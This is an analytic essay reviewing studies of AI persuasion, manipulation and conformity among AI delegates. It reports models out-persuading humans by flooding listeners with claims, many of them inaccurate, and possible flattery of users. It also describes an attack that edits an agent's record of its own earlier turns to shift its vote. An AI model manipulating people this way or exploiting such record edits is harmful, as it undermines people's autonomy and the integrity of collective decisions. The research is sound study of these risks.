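The common idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason is hard to turn into a definition. Subliminal advertising would fit if it worked the way people imagine, with a flashed message making a viewer buy a drink without thinking about it at all. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics, including charm, guilt trips and nagging, and none of them bypasses thought so completely. A looser definition, covering any influence that doesn't work through reasons, is too broad. It would include dressing up for a job interview, since one good suit is little evidence of what a person is usually like. If emotion counts as part of reason, the definition also needs a way to tell which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

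Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago fits this account because he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless suspicion. Defenders of the account disagree about whose standards count. Using the manipulator's own standards implies that a fanatic who spreads a panic he sincerely feels isn't manipulating anyone, while using the correct standards requires somebody to know what they are. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, considers trickery the most influential account but argues that it fails. One difficulty is that nagging can be manipulative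 without tricking anyone.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as "hidden influence" that subverts another person's power to decide. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same three authors, adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. This account fits a shop that works out when a customer is lonely and shows her an advertisement then. It fits guilt trips and peer pressure less well, because the victims usually notice them.

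Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation by where an influence leads, not how it works. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has been shown all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think, given how hard the choice is, but she doesn't have to reason well. Tarsney defines deception the same way, but for beliefs instead of choices. His definition doesn't require the speaker to have intentions, because it is controversial whether AI systems have any and a harmful influence is dangerous either way. Nor does it require secrecy, because advertisements can manipulate people who know exactly what advertisements are for.

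### Four cases at the dam

Suppose the river delegate wants a farmer to support opening the dam's gates for six weeks, and tries four approaches.

It could send her a brief of true statements about the fish, the birds and the money anglers spend in town, but leave out that the last two weeks would take water her crops need. It could tell her a moving and accurate story about a family downstream that lost its living when the fish stopped coming. It could work out from her messages that she is an anxious person, and describe the river's decline in the most frightening terms that are still true. Or it could make forty claims about fish, soil, tourism and water law in fifteen minutes, when she has time to check two.

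| Is it manipulation? | Getting round reason | Trickery | Hidden exploitation | Better conditions for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but one-sided brief | No, because she reasons about what she reads | Yes, if the delegate knows that the missing fact matters | Yes, if it exploits her trust by posing as a balanced summary | Yes, if the missing fact would reverse her choice |
| Moving, accurate story | Only if emotion is no part of reason | Yes, if it makes her feel more than the facts warrant | Probably not, because she can tell that it is meant to move her | Yes, if she would choose differently after learning how rare such cases are |
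| Argument fitted to her personality | Yes, if her anxiety does the work | Yes, if it frightens her more than the risk warrants | Yes, if she doesn't know about the profile | Only if it leads her to a choice she would reject |
| Flood of claims | Unclear, because it overloads her reason | Yes, if the delegate expects her to mistake quantity for strength | Unclear, because she can see the flood | Yes, if she would choose differently with time to check |

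The brief is hard to judge from its text alone. A lawyer's closing speech also leaves out whatever helps the other side, but jurors know a lawyer is speaking and that they will hear from the opponent too. If the brief were headed "Summary for farmers", it would mislead, because readers expect a summary to contain the important facts. Tarsney gives the example of a politician who announces that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" when he knows that everyone will, which is true but leaves listeners with a false belief.

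A rule against emotional stories would bring back the problem that Sanders and Young raised, since it would silence people who can best explain a harm by describing it. Noggle's account is more useful here than the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Grief for the family is appropriate if the family did lose its livelihood. The delegate acts wrongly if it knows that this was the only such family in the valley and lets the farmer assume there were hundreds. The fault then lies in which facts the delegate chose to present, as it does in the brief.

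Fitting an argument to the listener can also be legitimate. Rawls's overlapping consensus depends on people accepting a principle for reasons drawn from their own beliefs, so someone has to find those reasons. Telling the farmer that her grandchildren will need a healthy river appeals to what she values, while frightening her because she frightens easily exploits a weakness. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, because worry about one's grandchildren reflects both a value and a weakness.

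Tarsney's definition fits the flood of claims best, because his conditions include time to deliberate. Even if all the claims are true and the farmer knows what the delegate is doing, she is worse placed to judge than if she had heard five claims and checked them.

Tarsney's definition also has weaknesses. It does not count a trick as manipulation if it leads a person to a conclusion she would have reached anyway. He accepts this, but a principal may want her delegate to respond to reasons, not merely to reach the right conclusion. The definition also assumes that there is something she would endorse. The undecided woman who agrees with whichever argument she hears first could receive all the information and still reach either conclusion, depending on the order in which she heard it. To apply the test, researchers would have to record what many people choose at first, what they choose after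 hearing the AI, and what they endorse after studying the question properly. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, which he considers unrealistic at scale.

### Human deliberation as a standard

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a standard that is easier to apply. Deliberative polls have already recorded how people's opinions change after a balanced discussion. The researchers argue that if a conversation with an AI system moves people in the same direction, that is some reason to think the influence is benign. The distinction between persuasion and manipulation also matters legally because Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act targets harmful manipulation.

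The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics including taxes, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each one a topic and one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade, and they encouraged participants to treat the models as discussion partners.

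Participants who discussed their topic talked for ten minutes on average, and about 44% reported that the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, their average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political questions and the questions about chatbots. There was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice doesn't explain the result. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

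However, the conversations did not bring people closer together. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 on a ten-point scale. After the AI conversations, it was 0.03 wider, indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may flatter users by agreeing with them more than a political opponent would, though they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that nobody met an opponent in these conversations.

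Hewitt and colleagues call the benchmark procedural because people can accept it without agreeing on which opinions are correct. But it measures the direction of change, so a chatbot could pass by frightening people into the conclusions that poll participants had reached by argument. The researchers acknowledge that similar results don't prove a similar process.

The other main objection is that deliberation itself can mislead people. Experts choose what goes into the briefings, and no choice is neutral. Przeworski's worry about false causal claims applies here. If a briefing contained a false claim, a chatbot that repeated it would look benign, and a chatbot that corrected it would look manipulative. For this reason Hewitt and colleagues advise researchers to investigate large differences case by case and don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They also left out many questions,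 such as those on immigration, because the relevant information had changed within a few years.

The standard is therefore most useful as a warning. If an AI delegate moved farmers and conservationists in a direction that no balanced discussion ever had, somebody should find out why. The standard can't be applied to a question on which nobody has held a poll, and, like the polls, it can't separate changes in belief from changes in value.

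### How far AI moves opinions

The models in DeliberationBench only had to discuss. Models instructed to persuade have larger effects, and the most extensive experiments suggest that they achieve these effects by supplying information.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values,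 did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

Fitting the argument to the listener made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender and political allegiance. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one. The tailored argument is perhaps the case that people fear most, but in these experiments the flood of claims was much more effective. (They didn't test detailed personality profiles, or a delegate that has known its principal for years.)

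The claims also became less accurate as persuasion increased. Across all the conversations, the fact-checking system rated 81% of claims as accurate. But in the conditions that the researchers identified as the most persuasive, a model made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more convincing. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce more evidence runs out of good evidence.

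A second set of experiments compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,923 people to be persuaded in text conversations, mostly on ten British policy questions. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and some had weeks to prepare.

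| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't improve them by a statistically significant amount. When the AI had to write messages of about 50 words and take a minute and a half over each, as the debaters did, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness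 very closely, more closely than the number of accurate claims did.

Listeners were almost entirely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had hardly any relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims left people feeling they had learned a lot as often as accurate ones did. On Tarsney's definition, the number of claims alone doesn't show that these conversations were manipulative, since the listeners might have endorsed their new opinions after checking everything, though they had no chance to check.

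The same researchers also measured behaviour. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a company that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect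 on a new donation.

Most of the changes in policy views from the weekend in Dallas also disappeared within ten months, so this fading doesn't show that the original influence was illegitimate. It does limit how much a single conversation can do, but repeated conversations might renew the effect, and a principal would presumably talk to her delegate more than once.

### Models with a moral outlook

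All of those experiments measured policy opinions or donation decisions, which can change without any change in values. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring values.

Researchers made two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from deontology, with its duties and prohibitions, and one that argued from utilitarianism. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the versions and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all the dilemmas once more without help.

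In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a greater good, so the two moral views conflict. In the other ten, the act does too little good to justify the harm, so it is wrong on both views. A standard method uses the answers to measure two inclinations separately, which a simple count can't do. The utilitarian score *U* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the views agree, minus the share she rejects when they conflict. The deontological score is the share she rejects when they conflict, divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts when the views agree and six out of ten when they conflict has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a deontological score of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Both scores can be high, because a person may care about consequences and also hate doing harm.

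Each version of the model raised the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

The dilemmas specify what will happen, so new information about consequences should matter less than it does for a policy. That makes the study better evidence of a value update than anything in the deliberative polls. But Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have believed the stated outcomes. Participants also answered the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the model, and some may have remembered their conclusions without changing their general outlook. Two weeks is also a short time, given how much the policy effects had faded after several months. Of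 the 160 people who started, 34 did not finish all three rounds.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect carried over to subjects the model had never mentioned. After the dilemmas, participants considered 11 new policies, such as legal euthanasia and compulsory military service. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological model strengthened people's deontological inclination, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. They found no comparable effect for the utilitarian model, perhaps because people who focus on consequences can still disagree about what they will be. Participants answered immediately after the conversations, so this experiment can't show how long the effect on policy views would last.

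### Protecting the principals

The listeners in these experiments were all human, so the results are directly relevant to ratification. A principal who discusses a proposed change with her delegate by text is in much the same position as the people in the experiments. Her position may be worse, because she chose the delegate to represent her, while they were talking to strangers. The experiments don't show how easily AI delegates would sway one another.

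Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI that argued for it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person who did. If the principals behind the 40 conservation seats responded the same way when an AI delegate asked them to adopt the farmers' values, about 19 seats would move, and the farmed share of the reserve would rise from 0.60 to 0.79. This estimate is almost certainly too high, since values are probably harder to change than policy opinions and some of the 48% might have switched anyway. But even a much smaller effect would be a problem if most of the principals who switched returned to their old views after the farmers had ploughed the land.

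The parliament could therefore ask for ratification twice, several months apart, and count only approvals that last. It should also limit how often a delegate may ask, because a tireless delegate could put the same proposal to its principal every day until she agreed just to end the conversation. Some philosophers count pressure as manipulation even when nobody hides or misrepresents anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes nagging among its examples.

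The wording of the question also matters. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the numbers mean the same thing. A delegate has to describe the choice in some way, but that doesn't excuse it for picking whichever wording gets the result it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, but isn't therefore entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. Having both sides write the question would be a reasonable safeguard.

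Persuasive success is also weak evidence that the persuader is right. Lyu and colleagues used a single underlying model to move people toward opposing moral outlooks, changing only its instructions. Success can be less informative when the advocate is more skilful. Suppose a mediocre advocate convinces 30% of listeners when right and 10% when wrong. A listener who gave the conclusion a 50% chance beforehand and is now convinced should give it 75%. If a brilliant advocate convinces 80% of listeners when right and 60% when wrong, the same listener should give it only 57% after being convinced.

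She can't respond to this by refusing all influence, and neither can the parliament. The records of when fish spawn are an influence too. A ban on changing anyone's mind would leave the delegates with only votes and bargains, and the conservation delegates would go on rejecting a farming method that spares the wildlife. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested keeping deliberation separate from competition instead, which would reduce the motive to manipulate.)

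Rules about particular methods look more promising. Limiting the speed and length of messages removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. A parliament could easily impose such a limit, but principals would also receive fewer true and useful facts. Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", separate AI systems that add missing context to what another system writes, and a requirement to disclose which model produced a text and what instructions it had. A farmer who could read the delegate's instructions would at least know whether it was trying to inform her or to win her over. Disclosure may not be enough by itself, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Somebody also has to ensure that the defensive system is neutral.

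Checking facts does little to protect a person's values. A model can argue for deontology without making a false claim, so a defensive system that checks facts would find nothing to correct. The principal could instead hear from a capable advocate on each side, with the order varied between principals. Lyu and colleagues gave each participant only one of the two models, so we can't tell from their results what people would have concluded after arguing with both.

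## What happens when AI delegates argue with one another

AI delegates in a value parliament would argue mostly with each other. If a delegate changes its view during a debate, one defence of letting it vote on the new view is that the conversion is a sign of a good argument. This defence works only if the argument caused the conversion, which researchers can test by running the same software again without the argument.

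If a conservation delegate ends a debate by voting for more farming, it may have responded to the farmers' reasons, or it may have conformed to the others because of how many they were or how sure they sounded. It may also have drifted towards a default opinion, the answer its underlying language model tends to give whatever anyone says. Its own earlier text may also have influenced its vote. A language model writes each turn as a continuation of the text so far, so a small concession in one turn can lead to a larger one in the next.

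| Cause of movement | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Reasons | Show the agent its opponents' reasoning without their verdicts |
| Conformity | Show the agent its opponents' verdicts without their reasoning |
| Drift to a default | Start groups from opposite positions and see whether they end in the same place |
| The agent's own earlier text | Hide the agent's own turns, or put its name on somebody else's |

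A simpler control lets each agent speak without hearing the others. If its position still changes, the change must come from drift, its own text or chance.

### Debates with nobody listening

Besides simulating the Korean reactor panel, Jang and colleagues gave language models the profiles of fictional Korean citizens and had them debate national policy, such as whether parents should get tax breaks or cash. Each debate had six agents, three on each side, all running on the same model. Every agent spoke once in each of three rounds and could read everything said so far. The researchers asked each agent for its position before the debate and after every round, and kept the answers out of the transcript.

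Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split became a clear majority. The transcripts looked like real deliberation. By the last round, nearly every turn responded to a specific earlier point.

Jang and colleagues then repeated the debates as monologues, in which each agent saw only its own previous turns. For five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as in the debates. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in the debates, and 39% to 44% did so in the monologues. On whether to put the environment before economic growth, an average of 5.7 out of six GPT-6-sol agents ended up choosing the environment in both the debates and the monologues.

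This was more than random wavering. When the researchers asked the question again without letting the agents speak in between, GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers, but the groups stayed close to an even split. The agents apparently moved in one direction only after writing something, whether or not they heard from each other.

The other agents did have a small effect. A GPT-6-sol agent's final answer differed between a debate and a monologue 4.6 percentage points more often than it differed between two runs of the same monologue. The effect was clearest on the question of whether to protect the environment through stricter penalties or voluntary efforts, the only one that closely divided GPT-6-sol's profiles. On average, 2.5 of the six agents chose penalties after the debates, compared with 1.95 after the monologues.

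In the reserve example, suppose that 18 of the 20 conservation delegates who converted after a farmer's speech would also have converted if they had only written speeches to themselves. Then the farmers' argument caused at most two of the conversions, which account for 0.02 of the reserve instead of 0.2.

### Drift to a default opinion

Varying the agents' starting positions gives more direct evidence of drift. On six of the seven questions, groups of GPT-6-sol agents ended with similar splits whether they had started evenly divided, all on one side or all on the other. Some groups ended with a majority for a position that none of their agents had held at the start. Conformity can't explain this, because agents who follow the majority would have stayed unanimous. The agents weren't moving towards public opinion either. On five of the questions, the proportion of Koreans who held each view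 in national surveys lay outside the range in which the groups ended.

Jang and colleagues cite a similar 2024 finding by Taubenfeld and colleagues that simulated partisans drifted towards the underlying model's stance whatever their persona. But the stance a model drifts towards can differ from the one it gives without a persona. Without a profile, GPT-6-sol chose adapting to floods and heat over switching to renewable energy only 1% of the time. With the profiles of Korean citizens, it chose adaptation 97% of the time, and the evenly split groups ended up almost unanimously favouring it. A developer who tested only the model without profiles would therefore have predicted drift in the wrong direction.

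Some of the other models' results don't fit either default. On a housing question, GPT-4.1-mini's groups ended with about four of six agents on a side that fewer than a quarter of its profiles had chosen. The model never chose that side without a profile. Something in the writing or the exchange must have produced that majority.

The same problem appears in the simulated reactor panel, which can be compared with a human result. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents. The agents read short summaries of both sides, then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage of those taking a side who favoured resuming construction.

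| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | no equivalent |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

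The models started far apart, but all six ended with a majority for halting construction, with or without a debate. All six could state the real outcome when asked directly. The three rounds of short speeches captured little of the real session, but that can't explain why the monologues produced much the same result.

Six models from four developers moved to the same side. This is worrying for a value parliament, because delegates from several companies might still all drift in one direction.

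### The pull of an agent's own words

Jang and colleagues prevented most changes of side by adding a sentence to each agent's instructions before the first round, saying which side the agent supported. The share of agents changing side fell from about half to 1% or less in GPT-6-sol, and to between 1% and 27% in the other models. The sentence usually had this effect even when the researchers had assigned the position themselves.

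The agents seem to have kept their positions because of what they themselves went on to write. In another run, GPT-6-sol agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none of them left it. When the researchers hid an agent's own turns before asking for its position, 47% left. Hiding an ally's turn made no difference.

These agents mostly kept their position when their instructions stated it, and about half abandoned it when the instructions did not. The opponents' arguments had little to do with either result. This makes a fixed mandate easy to give an AI delegate, at least for a short debate, and a free mandate harder to defend.

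In a more targeted test, Jang and colleagues gave each agent in the reactor simulation one short argument against its current position, varying only the argument's label.

| Label on the argument | GPT-6-sol agents who switched | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own previous turn | 93% | 81–93% |
| No source | 75% | 36–91% |
| An expert on the issue | 34% | 15–76% |
| Another participant | 18% | 10–57% |

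If the agents had weighed only the argument, the label would have made no difference. Some distrust of other participants is sensible, since they may be arguing for their own interests, but that can't explain why so many agents switched when they read the argument under their own name. An agent may take its supposed earlier turn as a sign that it has already changed its mind, and try to stay consistent. It may also read the turn as an instruction. Jang and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right.

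Other experiments find the same effect, but its size varies. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then told each model that its previous answer had been some other number, without giving any argument for that number. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 came to prefer the planted answer 80% to 100% of the time. The other five, which were mostly newer, did so only 12% to 42% of the time. Even so, seven of the eight models still preferred the planted answer in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it, after reading an argument for their true original view. (The exception, Qwen-2.5, kept it in 86%.)

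These rates are much lower than the 81% to 93% in the reactor simulation, at least for the newer models. The two tests used different models and questions, but an agent that reads reasons under its own name may also be easier to persuade than one that reads only a number.

An opponent could attack a delegate by editing the record of what it had said instead of debating it. Editing the conservation delegate's record might win its vote more easily than a good argument about the river would. A parliament of AI delegates would need to protect those records as carefully as it protects the vote count.

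### Following the others

How often a model changes its verdict depends heavily on the model and on which model speaks first. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, three models judged 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose disputes that had divided the forum's users. In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations, and could then revise their verdicts for up to three more rounds.

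| Pair | Agreed immediately | Disputes in which each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 disputes. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of them and GPT-4.1 in six. They eventually agreed on 290, so at least 284 of those were settled on GPT-4.1's original verdict. GPT-4.1 was also more lenient, finding the person who posted the story blameless in about 80% of cases, compared with about half for Gemini. A panel of the two would therefore be nearly as lenient as GPT-4.1 alone.

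In a second format, the models spoke in turn, so later speakers saw earlier verdicts before giving their own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed strongly to those earlier verdicts, and that speaking order shaped both models' verdicts. GPT-4.1 might have had the better arguments in the first format, but perhaps it seldom changes a verdict it has written and is easily influenced before it writes one. The influence of its own text would explain both tendencies.

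Wang and Koch varied the number of opponents an agent faced. In each trial, one agent judged a dilemma, read arguments by three copies of the same model with assigned positions, and judged again. The two less capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence in their original answer fairly steadily as opponents replaced supporters. The five more capable models stayed confident even when two of the three peers disagreed, and three of them were more confident then than when all three peers agreed. When all three peers disagreed, the less capable models gave their original answer a probability below one half in 91.5% of trials, compared with 41.5% for the more capable models.

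The experiment doesn't isolate conformity, however, because every extra opponent also brought an extra argument. A model that moved further when facing three opponents might have been responding to the number of opponents or to their arguments. The more capable models were also mostly newer, so their resistance may be due to newer training methods rather than greater ability.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from questions with known answers. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a small language model debate 2,400 questions about facts, morals and safety. For comparison, the same agents reconsidered each question for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. When the agents started with a two-to-one split and ended up unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time across the three models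 tested. An initial majority that was wrong usually persisted and gained the third vote. On the questions with known answers, debate left the agents unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than separate reflection did. It improved accuracy by only about one point over a simple vote on their first answers, and for one of the models that gain might have been due to chance.

Deliberative theorists had already worried that discussion makes voters less independent, and Batra and colleagues measured the loss. If ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right, three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters. This equals three when there is no correlation and one when the agents are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, they were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters after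 twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of separate reflection.

Moral disputes have no agreed set of correct answers to check against, so these errors can't be counted when delegates argue about what matters. But a value parliament also relies on its delegates to catch each other's factual mistakes. If three delegates agree after a long debate that a new farming method doesn't harm wildlife, their agreement may be only slightly stronger evidence than one delegate's opinion.

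### Evidence that reasons count

Batra and colleagues also measured the effects of peers' reasoning and verdicts separately. They showed agents either the verdicts of peers who disagreed with them or those peers' reasoning with the line stating the verdict removed. In Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the verdicts multiplied the odds that an agent would prefer a peer's answer to its own by about 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. On questions about values, reasoning accounted for roughly two thirds of the combined effect in all three models.

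This is the best evidence in these experiments that AI agents respond to something in an argument beyond its conclusion, but it doesn't prove that they respond to good reasons. A paragraph in favour of irrigation usually reveals its author's side, so removing the final verdict doesn't remove all pressure to conform. A long bad argument might also be as persuasive as a long good one. A stricter test would replace a sound argument with an unsound one of the same length and style and check whether fewer agents changed their positions.

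An agent's own account of why it changed can't settle the matter. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were going to change their answer, just after they had read their peers and before they had written any reasoning. Forced to answer immediately, the three models gave their eventual new answer 65%, 52% and 49% of the time. The figures for agents that changed their answer without hearing from peers were 22%, 35% and 13%. So the explanation a delegate writes may often come after the decision it is supposed to explain. (People can also be convinced before they can say why, so an early decision doesn't show that the argument had no effect.)

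The same caution applies to a more encouraging result from the Reddit disputes. When models that had disagreed reached the same verdict, their explanations also cited more of the same values. This overlap rose by 30% to 60% in those debates, but by only 6% to 17% in debates that ended without agreement. The models may have come to weigh the disputes in the same way, or they may have adopted a verdict first and then copied the explanation that came with it.

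Models also close a smaller share of the gap when an argument supports a position further from their own. Wang and Koch gave models persuasive arguments for positions between one and six points away from their own on the seven-point scale. When the gap was one or two points, the models closed 30% to 50% of it. When it was four or more, they closed only 7% to 24%. Controlling for how persuasive another model had rated each argument made little difference, so weaker arguments for distant positions don't seem to explain the pattern. The pattern didn't appear on factual questions, though only 17 were tested.

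Delegates who behaved like this would respond best to opponents they already nearly agreed with. The people who disagree most, those who want the dam's gates shut all year and those who want the river left alone, would gain least from the debate.

### An adversary that agreed from the start

A delegate that gives up its position may seem to be conforming even when no one has pressured it. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, convened 40 imaginary assemblies to write a constitution for a community of AI agents. A single model played every part in each assembly, including an idealist, a libertarian, a communitarian and a secretary. Half the assemblies also had a "Hegemon", an authoritarian who was supposed to oppose the rest. The debaters wrote proposals without seeing one another's, reacted to the pooled proposals, made final arguments, and voted on every provision of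 the secretary's draft.

In two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, the Hegemon voted for every provision. Its opening proposals, written before it had seen anyone else's, were already indistinguishable from a cooperative delegate's, so it had failed to play its role from the start rather than been won over by the others. The role was playable, since the Hegemon in another family, Z-AI, voted against 94% of the provisions.

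A community with a delegate like Mistral's Hegemon would have lost its representation before the session began, but the transcript would show only a polite, agreeable delegate. Comparing the delegate's opening statement with what its principals want would reveal the problem, which is a good reason to have delegates write that statement before they read anything.

Even a determined Hegemon had no detectable effect on the constitutions, since one vote in six couldn't defeat anything under majority rule. The order in which the agents ran had more effect. It was alphabetical by file name, so the digital rights expert went first in every session. Of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to someone's proposal, 36% came from that expert and about 15% from each of the other regular debaters.

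The debate changed the constitutions modestly. Ricaud and Galushko had separate models write each constitution twice, first from the opening proposals alone and then from the later discussion. The share of clauses about non-discrimination rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, while the share about transparency fell from 14.3% to 11.5%. These shifts were larger than chance would produce, but they aren't evidence that any delegate changed its position, since they might come from what the secretary included or left out.

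### The range of arguments

The agents were better at producing arguments than at responding to them. In the Korean policy debates, a GPT-6-sol agent gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides. Agents that never changed position did at least as well. In a smaller comparison, 85% to 87% of agents whose instructions or opening speech kept them from changing position gave reasons for both sides, compared with 61% of agents that were free to change. The fixed agents were also more respectful of opposing arguments. A parliament could therefore bring out most of the arguments without letting any delegate change its vote.

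The 40 constitutions also covered a wide range of topics. Their 627 clauses included a ban on resetting an agent to an earlier state without its consent, which has no close equivalent in human law. But the drafters seldom worked out the consequences of such ideas. No clause addressed whether an agent's consent would still bind the version of it that existed after the reset. The assemblies were useful for suggesting topics that human drafters might overlook, but much less useful for working out what to do about them.

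Agents can also make a wide range of arguments without representing a wide range of people. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol the original survey questions, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two priorities 46% to 47% of the time. Two real respondents matched in the same way did so 4% to 8% of the time. Some of the disagreement that a parliament is meant to represent was therefore missing before the agents began to argue. Nobody has yet checked whether the agents give the same arguments as the people they represent would, because the surveys recorded opinions and not reasons.

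### Stronger and differently trained delegates

None of these experiments tested the strongest systems at full capacity. Jang and colleagues used recent models but switched off the extended reasoning that many can do before answering, and limited each turn to a few sentences. Batra and colleagues chose small models because they needed access to their internal workings. The three models that judged the Reddit disputes are well out of date. A delegate with hours to think, access to the spawning records and a detailed memory of its principals' views might respond to arguments quite differently.

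The results on newer models give some reason to expect less conformity. In Wang and Koch's experiments, they were harder to fool about their own past answers and usually kept their judgment when a majority disagreed. But a useful delegate would also accept good arguments, and these experiments hardly tested whether any model can tell good arguments from bad ones on a question of values.

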